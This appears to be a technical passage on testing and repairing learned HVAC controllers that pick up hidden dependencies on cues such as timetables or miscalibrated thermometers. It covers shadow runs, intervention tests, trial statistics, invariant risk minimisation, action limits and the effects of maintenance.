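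Attribution maps, such as the saliency map that exposed the insect classifier, serve a similar purpose for images. They often calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A map shows which parts of the image affect the output, but it may not be clear which feature there is responsible. A bright patch over the platform could mean that the model is responding to people, or to the shadow that falls across it at rush hour. Small changes can also be misleading if the controller only switches fans on or off, since changing one pixel slightly will rarely change the decision. It is best to use the map to choose what to mask and then see whether the action changes.

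Luo and colleagues used importance scores in a similarly limited way. They calculated the scores with a method for neural networks and found good agreement with the standard analysis for random forests. They then used the scores, along with their knowledge of the plant, to choose which measurements to give the model. Two methods that analyse the same log can agree and still both give misleading results because of correlations in the log.

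### Shadow running

In shadow running, the learned controller computes actions from live data while the rule-based controller stays in charge. This tests the data connections as well as the model. During live operation, Luo and colleagues had missing readings, which their software filled with recent values if the gap was short. They noticed some other data faults only by watching the controller closely or when the plant disengaged it. Finding such problems is less stressful while the rule-based controller is still running the plant.

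Engineers can then compare the two controllers' decisions. Some disagreement is expected, since there would be no point in installing a new controller that always matched the old one, so only the largest disagreements are worth an engineer's time. Luo and colleagues made this comparison regularly, although their learned controller was already in use. Several times, they found that the rule-based controller had taken an action that the learned controller's limits did not allow, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits.

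Shadow running cannot test how a controller behaves once its own actions affect its data. The imagined car that brakes when its dashboard brake light comes on would perform well in a shadow run, because a human pressing the pedal would turn on the light, but it would fail once it took over. A building controller that uses equipment start-ups as a cue could fail in the same way, because during the shadow run the rule-based controller decides when equipment starts.

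The period before handover is a good time to interfere with the site, because the fans will keep running even if the learned controller decides to switch them off. The team can stop a clock, cover part of a camera's view or unplug a sensor that only the learned controller uses, and record what the controller would have done.

### Why an uneventful trial is weak evidence

Owners often want to see a new controller run for a couple of weeks before they accept it. Suppose it relies on a regularity that fails on 3% of days, independently from one day to the next. The chance that a trial of n days includes at least one failure is

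1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which is only 35% for a 14-day trial. Raising it to 95% takes 99 days. In general, for a regularity that fails on a fraction p of days, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p days.

| Regularity fails on | Chance that 14 days include a failure | Days needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of days | 77% | 29 |
| 3% of days | 35% | 99 |
| 1% of days | 13% | 299 |
| One day a year, on average | 4% | 1,092 |

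Real failures tend to cluster, which makes them harder to catch in a short trial. Three per cent of a year is 11 days. If these are consecutive, as in a summer closure, a 14-day trial starting on a random date has a 7% chance of overlapping them. The trial would have to run for about 11 months to have a 95% chance.

Staff also have to notice the failures. If they spot only half, the 35% falls to 19%. In a cooling plant, the only symptom may be a slightly higher electricity bill.

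All this applies to both shadow running and live trials. By contrast, a technician who stops the clock creates the failure on the first morning. The calculation is still useful for planning, because it shows which features an ordinary trial can cover and which the team has to test deliberately. A trial will probably include weekends, but public holidays, strikes and the change to summer time need their own tests.

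### Live tests with a fallback ready

Before the learned controller takes over, the team should make sure they can take control back. At the chiller plants, the rule-based controller ran everything by default, and the learned controller's recommendations took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. Control reverted automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action, and either company could also disable it by hand. In the Swiss office, the remote computer had to send a signal that alternated every 30 seconds, and Silvestri and colleagues set the default controller to resume if the connection failed.

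Each of these mechanisms is worth triggering on purpose, for example by unplugging the network cable. But a wrong cue may not trigger any of them, so during a live test someone needs to watch an independent instrument, such as a handheld carbon dioxide meter, and stop the test at a preset reading.

A controller's first hours can be difficult even without a hidden reliance. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran two advanced controllers for a month each in an occupied house in a cold climate. They estimate that the one that learned from data would take about a third less engineering effort to install in another house. However, it was difficult to start safely, and its model did not quite match the real states and actions of the equipment.

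In the live tests, technicians repeat the most worrying interventions on the real site. A technician can apply test gas to a carbon dioxide sensor in an empty room, start a second chiller before the load requires it, or move the start of the cleaners' shift. Bird and Layzell's circuits, which worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, are a reason to repeat at least one test after the technicians have removed their instruments.

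Some hidden dependencies show up only at this stage. At one plant, a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, and the learned controller had adapted by setting the chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F water. The chiller used the false reading in its control loop, so editing the learned controller's inputs might not have exposed the adaptation. Adding a known offset to the chiller's thermometer for an hour would have exposed it, because the supply temperature would have missed its target.

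Occupants sometimes run an intervention test by accident. On the afternoon of 16 August 2023, somebody in the Swiss office opened the door to a cooler neighbouring room. The temperature dropped sharply, and the learned controller closed the cooling valve. Although this is only one field observation, it shows that the controller was responding to something other than the hour and the weather.

### The live comparison at the chiller plants

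A live comparison measures whether the new controller is better than the old one. Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily at each site for three months, so that both ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also ran once on each day of the week in every two-week period. They discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller might still have been affecting the plant.

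They then sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within matching groups, and averaged the differences according to the time spent in each group. Suppose, for example, that the old controller uses 100 kW on mild days and 200 kW on hot ones, and the new one uses 90 and 190. If 60% of the new controller's days are mild, against 40% of the old one's, the raw averages are 130 kW for the new controller and 160 kW for the old, an apparent saving of 19%. The savings within the groups are only 10% and 5%, which average 7.5% with equal time in each.

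This method produced the savings of about 9% and 13%, and the learned controller stayed within its limits about as often as the rule-based controller. Preparatory work on the sites had also improved the rule-based controllers, so the savings over a typical plant might be larger. The learned controller did best in cool weather and at low load; there is less to optimise when the equipment is running close to capacity.

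This is good field evidence of savings but weak evidence about reliance. Both controllers worked with the same timetable and sensors, and the learned controller ran on alternate days for three months, or only about 45 days in total. By the earlier formula, it had a 75% chance of encountering at least one failure of a regularity that fails on 3% of days. No single version ran for the whole period either, because of daily retraining and some software fixes.

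Alternating the controllers daily introduced another incidental pattern, because the learned controller always took over a plant that the rule-based controller had run the day before. If the learned controller depended on this, perhaps because some slow process in the building recovered on the days in between, the trial could not have shown it. It would be sensible to end the trial with a few uninterrupted weeks under the learned controller.

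Other field trials have weaker designs. In the Swiss office, the rule-based controller ran for six days in late June 2023 and the first learned controller ran from 1 to 19 July. Silvestri and colleagues report that the learned controller had 69% less temperature violation and used 9% less cooling. They corrected for the weather by scaling each day's results according to its average temperature and sunshine, which assumes that cooling rises in proportion to both. They also excluded days with more than two and a half hours of lost connection, because the default controller had run for too much of those days. Later in July the building's operators lowered the temperature of the cooling water, so the team trained a new controller for the second half of the trial.

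*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on field trials in homes and commercial buildings. The reviewers judged that 71% of the papers used methods that may give unreliable estimates of performance. In the rest, cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, weighted by the length of each trial.

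Testing in only a few rooms is a common weakness, and it can conceal a reliance on the neighbours. Khabbazi and Kircher show mathematically that if energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, the overestimate as a fraction of the true saving is

(heat flow per degree to neighbouring rooms) / (heat flow per degree to the outdoors).

For a square room with two outside walls that insulate twice as well as the two inside ones, the ratio of inside to outside heat conductance is 2, so the true saving is a third of the reported one. For a room with no outside walls, none of the reported saving is real, because the controller lets the room cool and the rooms around it supply the missing heat. Once the owner installs the same controller throughout the building, no conventionally heated rooms remain to supply that heat.

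### What commissioning standards cover

Building owners already have a formal procedure, called commissioning, for accepting new systems. ASHRAE's *The Commissioning Process Requirements for New Buildings and New Systems* (2024) sets the minimum activities, documents and acceptance requirements from pre-design through occupancy and operation. It also covers new equipment in existing buildings, so it can apply to a learned controller installed in an old plant. ASHRAE's *Application of the Commissioning Process to New HVAC&R Systems* (2025) adds detail for heating, cooling and refrigeration. ISO's *Building commissioning process planning*, which reached the publication stage in late 2025, leaves specific planning methods to each country.

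The main activity for controls is functional performance testing, which the US standards institute NIST describes as verifying that the equipment and its control logic operate correctly. In data centres, according to ASHRAE's *Commissioning & Performance Validation*, commissioning runs through five levels, from factory tests of components to tests of all systems together under realistic conditions and failure scenarios.

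A rule-based controller suits this procedure because it has a written sequence of operations to check against. NIST (2026) has developed test scripts for the control rules in ASHRAE's Guideline 36, for use in a module that checks whether a control sequence conforms to a specified standard. A learned controller has no written sequence. A tester can check that it keeps the water below 45 °F, but no document specifies how many pumps it should run at a given time. Expected responses like those Luo and colleagues wrote down could partly substitute for a written sequence.

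The failure scenarios also need to include changes in which nothing fails. Commissioning engineers routinely ask what happens when a pump trips or the power fails, but they have no obvious reason to ask what happens when a timetable changes or someone moves the chairs. The owner can give them a reason by requiring the system to work independently of a particular feature. For the platform, the requirement might be that the fans start within a minute of carbon dioxide passing its limit, whether the clock is right, wrong or stopped. An ordinary functional test can then check this.

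Acceptance at handover also depends on the system staying as it was when tested. A controller that retrains every night changes slightly each time, and the commissioning team won't return daily to retest it. Tests on the model can run automatically after each retraining, with the previous version staying in place if the new one fails. Because the site tests can't be run this way, the handover documents should record which site tests the team ran, on which version of the model, and how large the responses were.

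## Choosing what to do about a reliance that has been found

Suppose an intervention test shows that the fans on the platform follow the clock. The owner can keep the clock and maintain it, remove it, retrain the controller to depend on it less, buy a better sensor, or restrict what the controller may do. Some of these measures work much better in combination. Sometimes the owner only needs to document the reliance.

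### Keeping the feature and protecting it

A train timetable predicts crowds well, so a controller that uses one can start the fans before the air goes stale. An owner who wants to keep that advantage can make the timetable a declared input. The controller then reads the train operator's published schedule instead of a clock on the wall, and a named person keeps the input up to date and adds concerts to it.

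The chiller plants are a field example of a reliance worth keeping, at least for a while. The controller that Luo and colleagues built had adapted to a chiller thermometer that read 2 °F high. Forcing a 45 °F setpoint would have produced water at 43 °F, colder than needed. Labeling the thermometer with a request that technicians call the controller's owner before touching it costs almost nothing.

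Keeping the feature unchanged only works if the owner controls it. A building manager can lock a thermostat, but can't stop a tenant from starting a night shift or a highway agency from repainting a line.

### Removing the input

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory experiment that measured the losses and gains from removing a reliance. The networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green so that colour predicted the label better than shape did in training, and reversed the link between colour and label for the final test.

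An ordinary network classified 87% of digits correctly in training and 17% in the final test, where the link between colour and label was reversed. A network given only grey digits scored about 73% in both. Removing colour therefore lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points in training and raised it by 56 in the test.

Colour is easy to strip from a picture. A timetable is harder to strip from a building's data, because other inputs may follow it. In the platform example, suppose the developer deletes the clock, but the lift records still let the model reconstruct its guess with a typical error of 25 people instead of 20. The table shows the result, along with what happens if the owner also buys a people counter with an error of 10. (These numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that the sensor and the counter both read exactly 400.)

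| Repair | Weight on the timetable | Typical error on ordinary days | Estimate when 400 people come to a concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 19 | 130 |
| Remove the clock, leave the lift records | 0.85 | 23 | 144 |
| Remove the clock and the lift records | 0 | 60 | 400 |
| Add the people counter | 0.20 | 9 | 341 |
| Add the counter, remove the clock and the lift records | 0 | 10 | 400 |

Deleting only the clock raises the error by just four people. This small rise is a warning, because if a test has shown that an input matters a great deal and deleting it hardly raises the error, the model has probably found a substitute. A developer can check by training a small model to predict the deleted input from the remaining ones. If it succeeds, the remaining inputs still contain that information.

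With only the noisy sensor, removing the timetable triples the error on ordinary days, and an owner might reasonably refuse to do it. The counter reduces that increase to one person, so it makes sense to improve the measurement first and remove the timetable afterwards.

The new sensor has to fail for different reasons from the old one. Two carbon dioxide sensors that recalibrate themselves using the week's lowest reading will make the same mistake in a ward that is never empty, so their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

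### Varying the controller's actions on purpose

If the logged actions hardly vary, the developer needs new data. For this reason, the chiller-plant team discarded the rule-based controller's much larger log and trained only on data their own controller collected while exploring.

Their controller explored fairly cautiously. Every five minutes, ten networks predicted the energy use of each candidate action. The controller normally added the networks' disagreement to their average prediction and took the action with the lowest score, which favoured actions whose effects were well established. In 5% of decisions it subtracted the disagreement instead, which favoured actions that had low predicted energy use but on which the networks disagreed. It then chose an action at random, with better-scoring actions more likely to be picked. At 288 decisions a day, that is about 14 experiments daily,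 all within the plant's limits as far as the model could predict.

These experiments were not coin tosses. The choice still depended on the state of the plant, so some of the old correlation between actions and conditions could survive. Tossing a coin gives a cleaner answer. In the earlier invented plant, each pump uses 30 kW. Suppose that power also varies by about 40 kW for other reasons, and that a coin decides between one pump and two on 60 well-separated occasions, giving 30 of each. The uncertainty in the measured difference is then

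40 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 10 kW,

so the pump's effect is about three times its uncertainty.

Discarding the old log also has a drawback, since it may be the only record of a season in which the learned controller has not yet run. Giving the old records less weight is a possible compromise.

Varying the fans won't help on the platform, because the fans don't affect when the trains arrive. The developer needs more records from concerts and strikes, or can give more weight to the few that exist. If 1% of the logged moments come from concerts and each is counted ten times, the estimate for a crowd of 400 improves from 180 to 312, but the typical error on ordinary days rises from 22 to 43.

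### Scrambling inputs during training

A developer who can't wait for a concert can break the link artificially by replacing the clock's guess in some training records with its guess from another moment. If the crowd has a standard deviation of 100 people, scrambling 10% of the records this way cuts the clock's weight from 0.9 to 0.6. The concert estimate rises from 130 to 220, and the ordinary error from 19 to 27. Scrambling half the records raises the estimate to 323 and the error to 45. An advantage over deleting the input is that the developer can choose how far to reduce the clock's weight.

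Scrambling the wrong input increases the reliance. If the developer scrambles 10% of the crowd sensor's readings, perhaps to prepare the controller for a broken sensor, the weight on the clock rises to 0.93, because a controller that has to work without its sensors must rely on its remaining inputs. The traffic-signal controllers that learned to work with dead detectors could use the time since the last green light instead, which is fine for a junction but would be a poor guide to a crowd.

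### Invariant risk minimisation

Scrambling requires the developer to know which input is the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation for cases where this is unknown. The developer collects data from several environments, such as different seasons or sites, and trains the model to rely on features whose relationship to the right answer is the same in all of them.

One of their examples translates easily to a chiller plant. Let X₁ be a cause of the cooling demand, Y the demand itself, and X₂ a reading that follows demand, such as the number of chillers running:

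Y = X₁ + noise, and X₂ = Y + more noise.

X₁ and the first noise each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The second noise always has a variance of 1. A model that uses both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, while a model that uses X₁ alone gives it a weight of exactly 1 in both. X₂ is the better predictor in the log, but the method rejects it because its weight changes between environments.

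In general, let Φ turn the raw inputs into features, let w turn the features into a prediction, and let Rₑ be the average error in environment e. The method chooses Φ and w to minimise

Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best possible choice for Φ in every environment e separately.

This is very hard to solve, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

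The slope is zero when scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. The number λ sets how much weight training gives to bringing the slope to zero, relative to ordinary accuracy.

In the coloured-digit experiment, colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the final test. Without anyone specifying that colour was the problem, invariant training produced a network that scored 71% in training and 67% in the test, not far below the network trained only on grey digits.

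*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proved that, in a simple linear setting, invariant risk minimization needs more environments than there are incidental features. A site with twelve such features would need at least thirteen suitably different environments, and few buildings have that many. In the non-linear case, the paper showed that a model can come close to the method's optimum and still behave like an ordinary model when conditions change enough.

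Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can be worse than ordinary training. In their example, one clue is right 90% of the time everywhere, while another is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test. The practical version had a test error of 0.38, against 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for a truly invariant model. More training environments would not have helped. All three models gave the same yes-or-no answers and differed only in confidence, but that difference would affect a controller that sets a fan speed from the size of the model's output.

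Kamath and colleagues also cite a benchmark study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which found that ordinary training, done well, matched the best specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped to invent one specialised method, invariant risk minimisation, so it's hard to attribute their finding to hostility towards such methods.

Ahuja and colleagues replied that the answer depends on how the misleading link arises. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares the two kinds of training on three versions of the coloured digits, each with a different source for the link. In Kamath and colleagues' summary of the argument, invariant training can have an advantage only if the environments overlap substantially.

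Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, accept much of the criticism and try to repair the method. They prove that if a model's error is small in every training environment, the penalty is small too, whichever features the model uses. A controller that predicts well from the clock in every season would therefore receive only a small penalty. Their repair applies the penalty to imaginary environments that differ more than the real ones do.

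| Training | Coloured digits | Natural pictures in several styles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.9% | 76.7% |
| Invariant, original | 64.7% | 75.5% |
| Invariant, repaired | 68.1% | 75.9% |

In the digits, a misleading link reverses, while in the natural pictures mainly the style changes. A broken timetable is more like the digits, so the first column is more relevant here, although few links in a building are as strong or reverse as completely. The repair still needed varied environments. In a separate simulation with two environments, making them more alike raised the error of the best repaired version more than fourfold.

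Other recent results are mostly discouraging. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that invariant risk minimisation performed poorly on real image collections, though it promotes a rival method. Some developers instead try to make inputs from different sites statistically similar. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that this often aligns the misleading feature instead of the cause, and some methods in its tests did worse than ordinary training. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites evidence that enforcing invariance strongly discards useful information, and describes reliable performance in new conditions as an open problem. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review for self-driving vehicles, still presents invariance as one of two ways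 to filter out misleading correlations.

For a single plant, the idea is probably more useful for diagnosis than for training. An engineer can fit a simple model to each season's data and look for inputs whose weights change between seasons. Those inputs are worth testing by intervention. Steady weights prove little, because the trains may have run to the same timetable all year.

### Estimating what a faulty sensor should read

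If the weak point is a sensor, software can check its readings against an estimate. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a heating and cooling controller that uses three neural networks and was tested in simulation. The first network estimates the indoor temperature from the previous 20 minutes of readings and airflow settings. The second uses the same history to compare this estimate with the sensor's current reading and selects one of them. The third uses the selected temperature, the time and the weather to set the airflow every 15 minutes.

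The team trained the first network on eight days of data, with 10% of the temperature readings replaced by random values between 10 and 40 °C. They trained the second on pairs of temperatures in which at least one was wrong, and the right answer was the one closer to the true value.

They then simulated a one-zone and a four-zone building in August in Riverside, California. The table gives how often the temperature left the comfort range (the violation rate) in the one-zone building.

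| Sensor faults | Standard learned controller | With the framework |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 40% of readings random | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| 80% of readings random | 17.9% | 2.5% |
| Random faults lasting five minutes each | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Across all the one-zone tests, violations fell by 73% to 92% when faults affected each reading independently, and by 50% to 89% when faults could persist. In the four-zone building with 80% of readings random, the rate in the worst-affected zone fell from 50% to 7%. Energy costs in that test rose by about 70%, presumably because the standard controller had been saving money by leaving people hot. With no faults, the framework cost 5% more to run in the one-zone building and almost nothing extra in the four-zone building.

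These faults were sudden jumps, and the benefit was already smaller when they lasted five minutes. If a thermometer instead read two degrees high throughout the eight days of training, the first network would learn to predict the high reading, and the second would be choosing between two wrong temperatures. The networks also receive the time, so protection against a bad thermometer may come partly from a greater reliance on the daily routine. Xu and colleagues compared their system only with an unprotected controller. When faults are rare, taking the median of the last few readings would also remove most isolated jumps, with little downside.

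### Replacing the controller with readable rules

An owner who thinks nobody can maintain a network with hidden dependencies may ask for its behaviour in a form people can read. Goldfeder, Trigo and colleagues tried this in a simulated office building in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently* (2025). They trained a controller on two weeks in July and ran it on four later fortnights, from August to November. They recorded its actions, averaged them over blocks of time, and replayed the averages as a fixed schedule.

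Holding settings constant in blocks of up to eight hours lost very little performance, because a building warms and cools slowly. Even week-long blocks, which allow only two sets of settings over the fortnight, beat the building's existing schedule. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the existing schedule was inefficient. An owner with an inefficient schedule might get much of the saving by changing a few setpoints in the rule-based controller, and would then have no hidden reliance to manage.

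However, the extracted schedule follows only the clock, so it doesn't adjust when a crowd arrives or a heatwave begins. The test was also lenient, since each schedule was run in exactly the weather that had produced it. A schedule made from a forecast would presumably do worse whenever the forecast was wrong.

Extracting a controller's rules makes its reliance visible. A facility manager can read "heating on at 5 am" and know that it needs changing when the tenant's hours change. For ventilation, rules based on measurements would be safer, such as starting a second fan when carbon dioxide passes a limit. Whoever extracts the rules should check how often, and in what conditions, their output differs from the original controller's.

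### Action limits and the return to the rule-based controller

Retraining takes time, and a reliance may survive it. Limiting the controller's authority reduces the harm in the meantime. The controller at the chiller plants had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measured results. It could guarantee that it met the limits on actions, for example by never asking a chiller for water outside 40–52 °F. The limits on results depended on the model's predictions, so a controller whose model relied on a wrong cue could break a limit while predicting that it would stay within it. A limit that protects people should apply directly to the action, or be enforced by a program outside the model using a separate sensor.

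Limits can also block useful behaviour. A cap of 45 °F on the chiller's setpoint would have prevented the controller from correcting for the bad thermometer. The cap should instead apply to the temperature of the water in the shared pipe.

An owner can also take a single decision away from the learned controller. Luo and colleagues let a set of rules decide how many chillers to run, because a chiller could start and stop only once every two hours and their model predicted just 15 minutes ahead. The learned controller made the other decisions. An owner who finds that only one action depends on a wrong cue can hand that action to rules and keep most of the savings.

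The plant also needs a way to switch back to the rule-based controller. The chiller plants had both automatic and manual ways to do this. After a manual shutdown, someone at Trane had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume. This is sensible because an automatic restart could move the plant back and forth between the two controllers while the fault remains.

The rule-based controller may share the reliance. If it starts the platform's fans on a timetable, it will fail on the same night as the learned controller. Running the fans at a fixed, fairly high speed wastes electricity but needs no clock, sensor or model, so it is a good last resort.

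### Weighing the repair against the risk

When only money is at stake, rough arithmetic is enough. Suppose a link has a 20% chance of breaking each year, and the plant then wastes $200 a day for 30 days before anyone notices. The expected loss is 0.2 × 200 × 30 = $1,200 a year, so a $5,000 repair would pay for itself in a little over four years. If someone noticed the fault within a week, the expected loss would fall to $280 a year, and the repair would hardly be worth making.

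This arithmetic doesn't apply to a platform full of people, where even a small chance of failure justifies an independent safeguard. Whichever option the team chooses, it should afterwards repeat the intervention test on every input that could carry the same information, because a repair can shift the reliance to another input, such as from the clock to the lifts.

| If the link breaks | Chance that it will | If repair is cheap | If repair is expensive |
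|---|---|---|---|
| Slight waste or discomfort | Low | Record it and repair it at the next retraining | Record it and keep the feature |
| Slight waste or discomfort | High | Remove the input and its substitutes, or scramble them in training | Make it a declared input that a named person updates |
| Large bills or damaged equipment | Low | Add an independent sensor, then remove the input | Protect the feature and tighten the action limits |
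| Large bills or damaged equipment | High | Collect data in which the link is broken, then retrain | Give the affected action back to the rule-based controller |
| Danger to people | Low or high | Repair and retest before the controller runs, and add a safeguard that doesn't use the feature | Keep the learned controller switched off, and check that the rule-based one doesn't share the reliance |

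## How maintenance and site changes break a working controller

A learned controller can pass every test at handover and then perform worse because a technician has fixed a thermometer. The best-documented example, from the chiller plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, is incomplete because their paper explains how the controller adapted to a bad thermometer but not what happened once somebody corrected it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from these plants as two live field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. The experiments lasted three months at each site, which left little time for maintenance to interfere.

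### The chiller's thermometer and the pipe's

Each chiller has a thermometer where the cold water leaves it, and adjusts its cooling until that thermometer matches the setpoint. Another thermometer measures the water in the pipe that all the chillers feed. The facility's upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C) applied to the water in this pipe. Chillers generally use less energy to make warmer water, so the learned controller kept the water in the pipe as close to that limit as it could.

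The chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the pipe's, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the controller discovered and describe it as recalibrating the sensors internally.

The paper does not say which thermometer was wrong, and the effect of a repair depends on that. Let c be the error of the chiller's thermometer and p the error of the pipe's, with c − p = 2. The chiller holds its own reading at 47 °F, so

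true water temperature = 47 − c, and pipe reading = 47 − c + p = 45.

The pipe's temperature reading is 45 °F in every case, but its true temperature varies. In the table, the setpoint is assumed to stay at 47 °F after a technician corrects the faulty thermometer.

| Faulty thermometer | True temperature before | True temperature after | Pipe reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller's, 2 °F high | 45 °F | 47 °F | 47 °F |
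| Pipe's, 2 °F low | 47 °F | 47 °F | 47 °F |
| Both (chiller's 1 °F high, pipe's 1 °F low) | 46 °F | 47 °F | 47 °F |

If the chiller's thermometer was wrong, the water was within the limit until the repair. After it, the learned controller's 47 °F setting produces water that really is 47 °F, which breaks the limit. The same repair would help a rule-based controller that always sets 45 °F, because its water would go from an unnecessarily cold 43 °F to 45 °F. If the pipe's thermometer was wrong, the learned controller had been breaking the limit all along, and some of its energy saving came from water warmer than the facility managers allowed. In that case, the repair would change only the displayed temperature.

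All this is inference, and Luo and colleagues report no such violation. Their field data do include a recalibration, however. When only one chiller is running, its thermometer and the pipe's thermometer measure nearly the same water, so a graph of one against the other should follow a diagonal line. In their graph, the points lie off the line until somebody calibrates the chillers' thermometers, when the readings jump. The paper does not say which setpoints the controller was using during this period. It also notes that the readings of even perfect thermometers may differ slightly because the thermometers are in different places.

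The plant's limit on actions would not have stopped a setpoint of 47 °F, which was within the permitted 40–52 °F. A pipe reading of 47 °F could have returned the plant to the rule-based controller, but only if the set tolerance was less than 2 °F. An error in the other direction would be harder to notice. If the chiller's thermometer had read 2 °F low, the controller would have learned to set 43 °F, and after the repair the water would have been at 43 °F. That is also within the limit, so the only symptom would have been a higher electricity bill.

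A careless repair could be worse than none. If the pipe's thermometer reads 2 °F low and a technician adjusts the chiller's thermometer to match it, a setpoint of 47 °F now produces water at 49 °F. Once the controller has relearned to set 45 °F, the water is at 47 °F but both thermometers read 45 °F, so comparing them can no longer reveal the error.

### Why daily retraining can be slow to recover

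The chiller-plant controller retrained every day on all the data collected so far, and frequent retraining is still practiced. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a controller for chilled-water valves that learns nightly on a device in the building, within fixed safety limits. Whether such a controller adapts to a recalibration within a day or two depends on how much weight it gives to old records.

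Here is a simplified illustration. Suppose the model estimates the offset between the two thermometers as a plain average over every day in its log, then adds that offset to 45 °F to get the setpoint. If the log has N days with an offset of 2 °F and n days since the repair with no offset, the estimate is

2 × N / (N + n).

With 90 old days, it falls as follows.

| Days since the repair | Offset still in the model | Chiller setpoint |
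|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 °F | 47.0 °F |
| 10 | 1.8 °F | 46.8 °F |
| 30 | 1.5 °F | 46.5 °F |
| 90 | 1.0 °F | 46.0 °F |
| 270 | 0.5 °F | 45.5 °F |

Halving the error takes as long as the period the old log covers, so a controller with two years of records would need another two years. A longer record therefore slows the recovery, although it normally makes a model more reliable.

A neural network might do better than a simple average of its records, because it could learn to work out the offset from the current difference between the two thermometers. But if that difference never changed in the log, training would not teach it to do this.

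The design of the chiller-plant trial could also have slowed recovery. The team trained the model only on data from the learned controller, which ran on alternate days, so ten days of new data would have taken about three weeks to collect. If the recalibration had caused a violation that returned the plant to the rule-based controller, the model would have had no new training data, and the learned controller would have set 47 °F again when somebody switched it back on.

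One field trial suggests that some models can adapt much faster. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that a learned heating controller adapted to a house within one or two days. It used a simple physical model of how the house gains and loses heat, with few parameters to fit. Some of those parameters still drifted to unrealistic values, including a negative one for sunlight, which implied that sunshine cooled the house, but the model's physical structure kept the controller's behaviour reasonable. However, the controller was adapting to a new site for the first time, so it did not have to outweigh months of outdated records.

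Giving old records less weight speeds up recovery. If each day counts 10% less than the day after it, the offset in the illustration falls to 0.7 °F instead of 1.8 °F after ten days. But by the next summer, the previous summer's records will have almost no weight in the model.

Correcting the log is better if somebody has measured the error. Suppose the chiller's thermometer read 2 °F high. The developer can subtract 2 °F from that chiller's old readings and from its old setpoints, because a past setpoint of 47 °F had the effect that 45 °F has now. The next retraining then uses consistent data. If the error grew gradually, the oldest records need a smaller correction, and the developer will need earlier calibration records to calculate it.

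Retraining can also hide a fault. Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas (2021), in *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance*, discuss models that learn a turbine's normal behaviour and flag any departure from it as a possible failure. Such a model needs updating after a sensor is recalibrated, but updating it while a part is wearing out would teach it that the worn turbine is normal, and the warning would disappear. Martinez and colleagues therefore advise against continuous retraining for fault detection. They also plan to consult maintenance work orders, because statistical alarms often cannot distinguish a recalibrated sensor from a worn part.

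### Other changes to the plant and its data

Mineral scale, biofilm and dirt build up in a chiller's heat exchangers over months or years, reducing its capacity and efficiency. Cleaning restores the efficiency at once. The buildup is a real physical condition, so a controller that has adapted to it was not relying on an incidental feature, but its model is out of date after the cleaning. The controller will overestimate how much power the chiller uses, and might run the cooling towers harder than is worthwhile to reduce that power use. The plant still uses less energy overall than before the cleaning, so probably nobody will notice that it could use even less.

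A replacement sensor may differ from the old one in error, response speed or exact position, even if it has the same part number. Kano and Fujiwara (2013), in *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, name differences between individual pieces of equipment as one of the main practical problems found in a survey of industrial users. The settings may differ too. For example, somebody may have turned off the weekly self-correction on a hospital ward's carbon dioxide sensor, and the replacement may arrive with it switched on.

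Renaming data can break a controller without anyone touching the equipment. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a company that moves to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its model's inputs during the transition. The model goes on using the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the model loses inputs it still depends on. A building could have the same problem if a software migration renames every sensor and leaves the old names frozen at their last values. If a controller still reads a pipe temperature stuck at 44 °F, the reading looks normal and stays below a 45 °F limit even when the actual temperature exceeds it.

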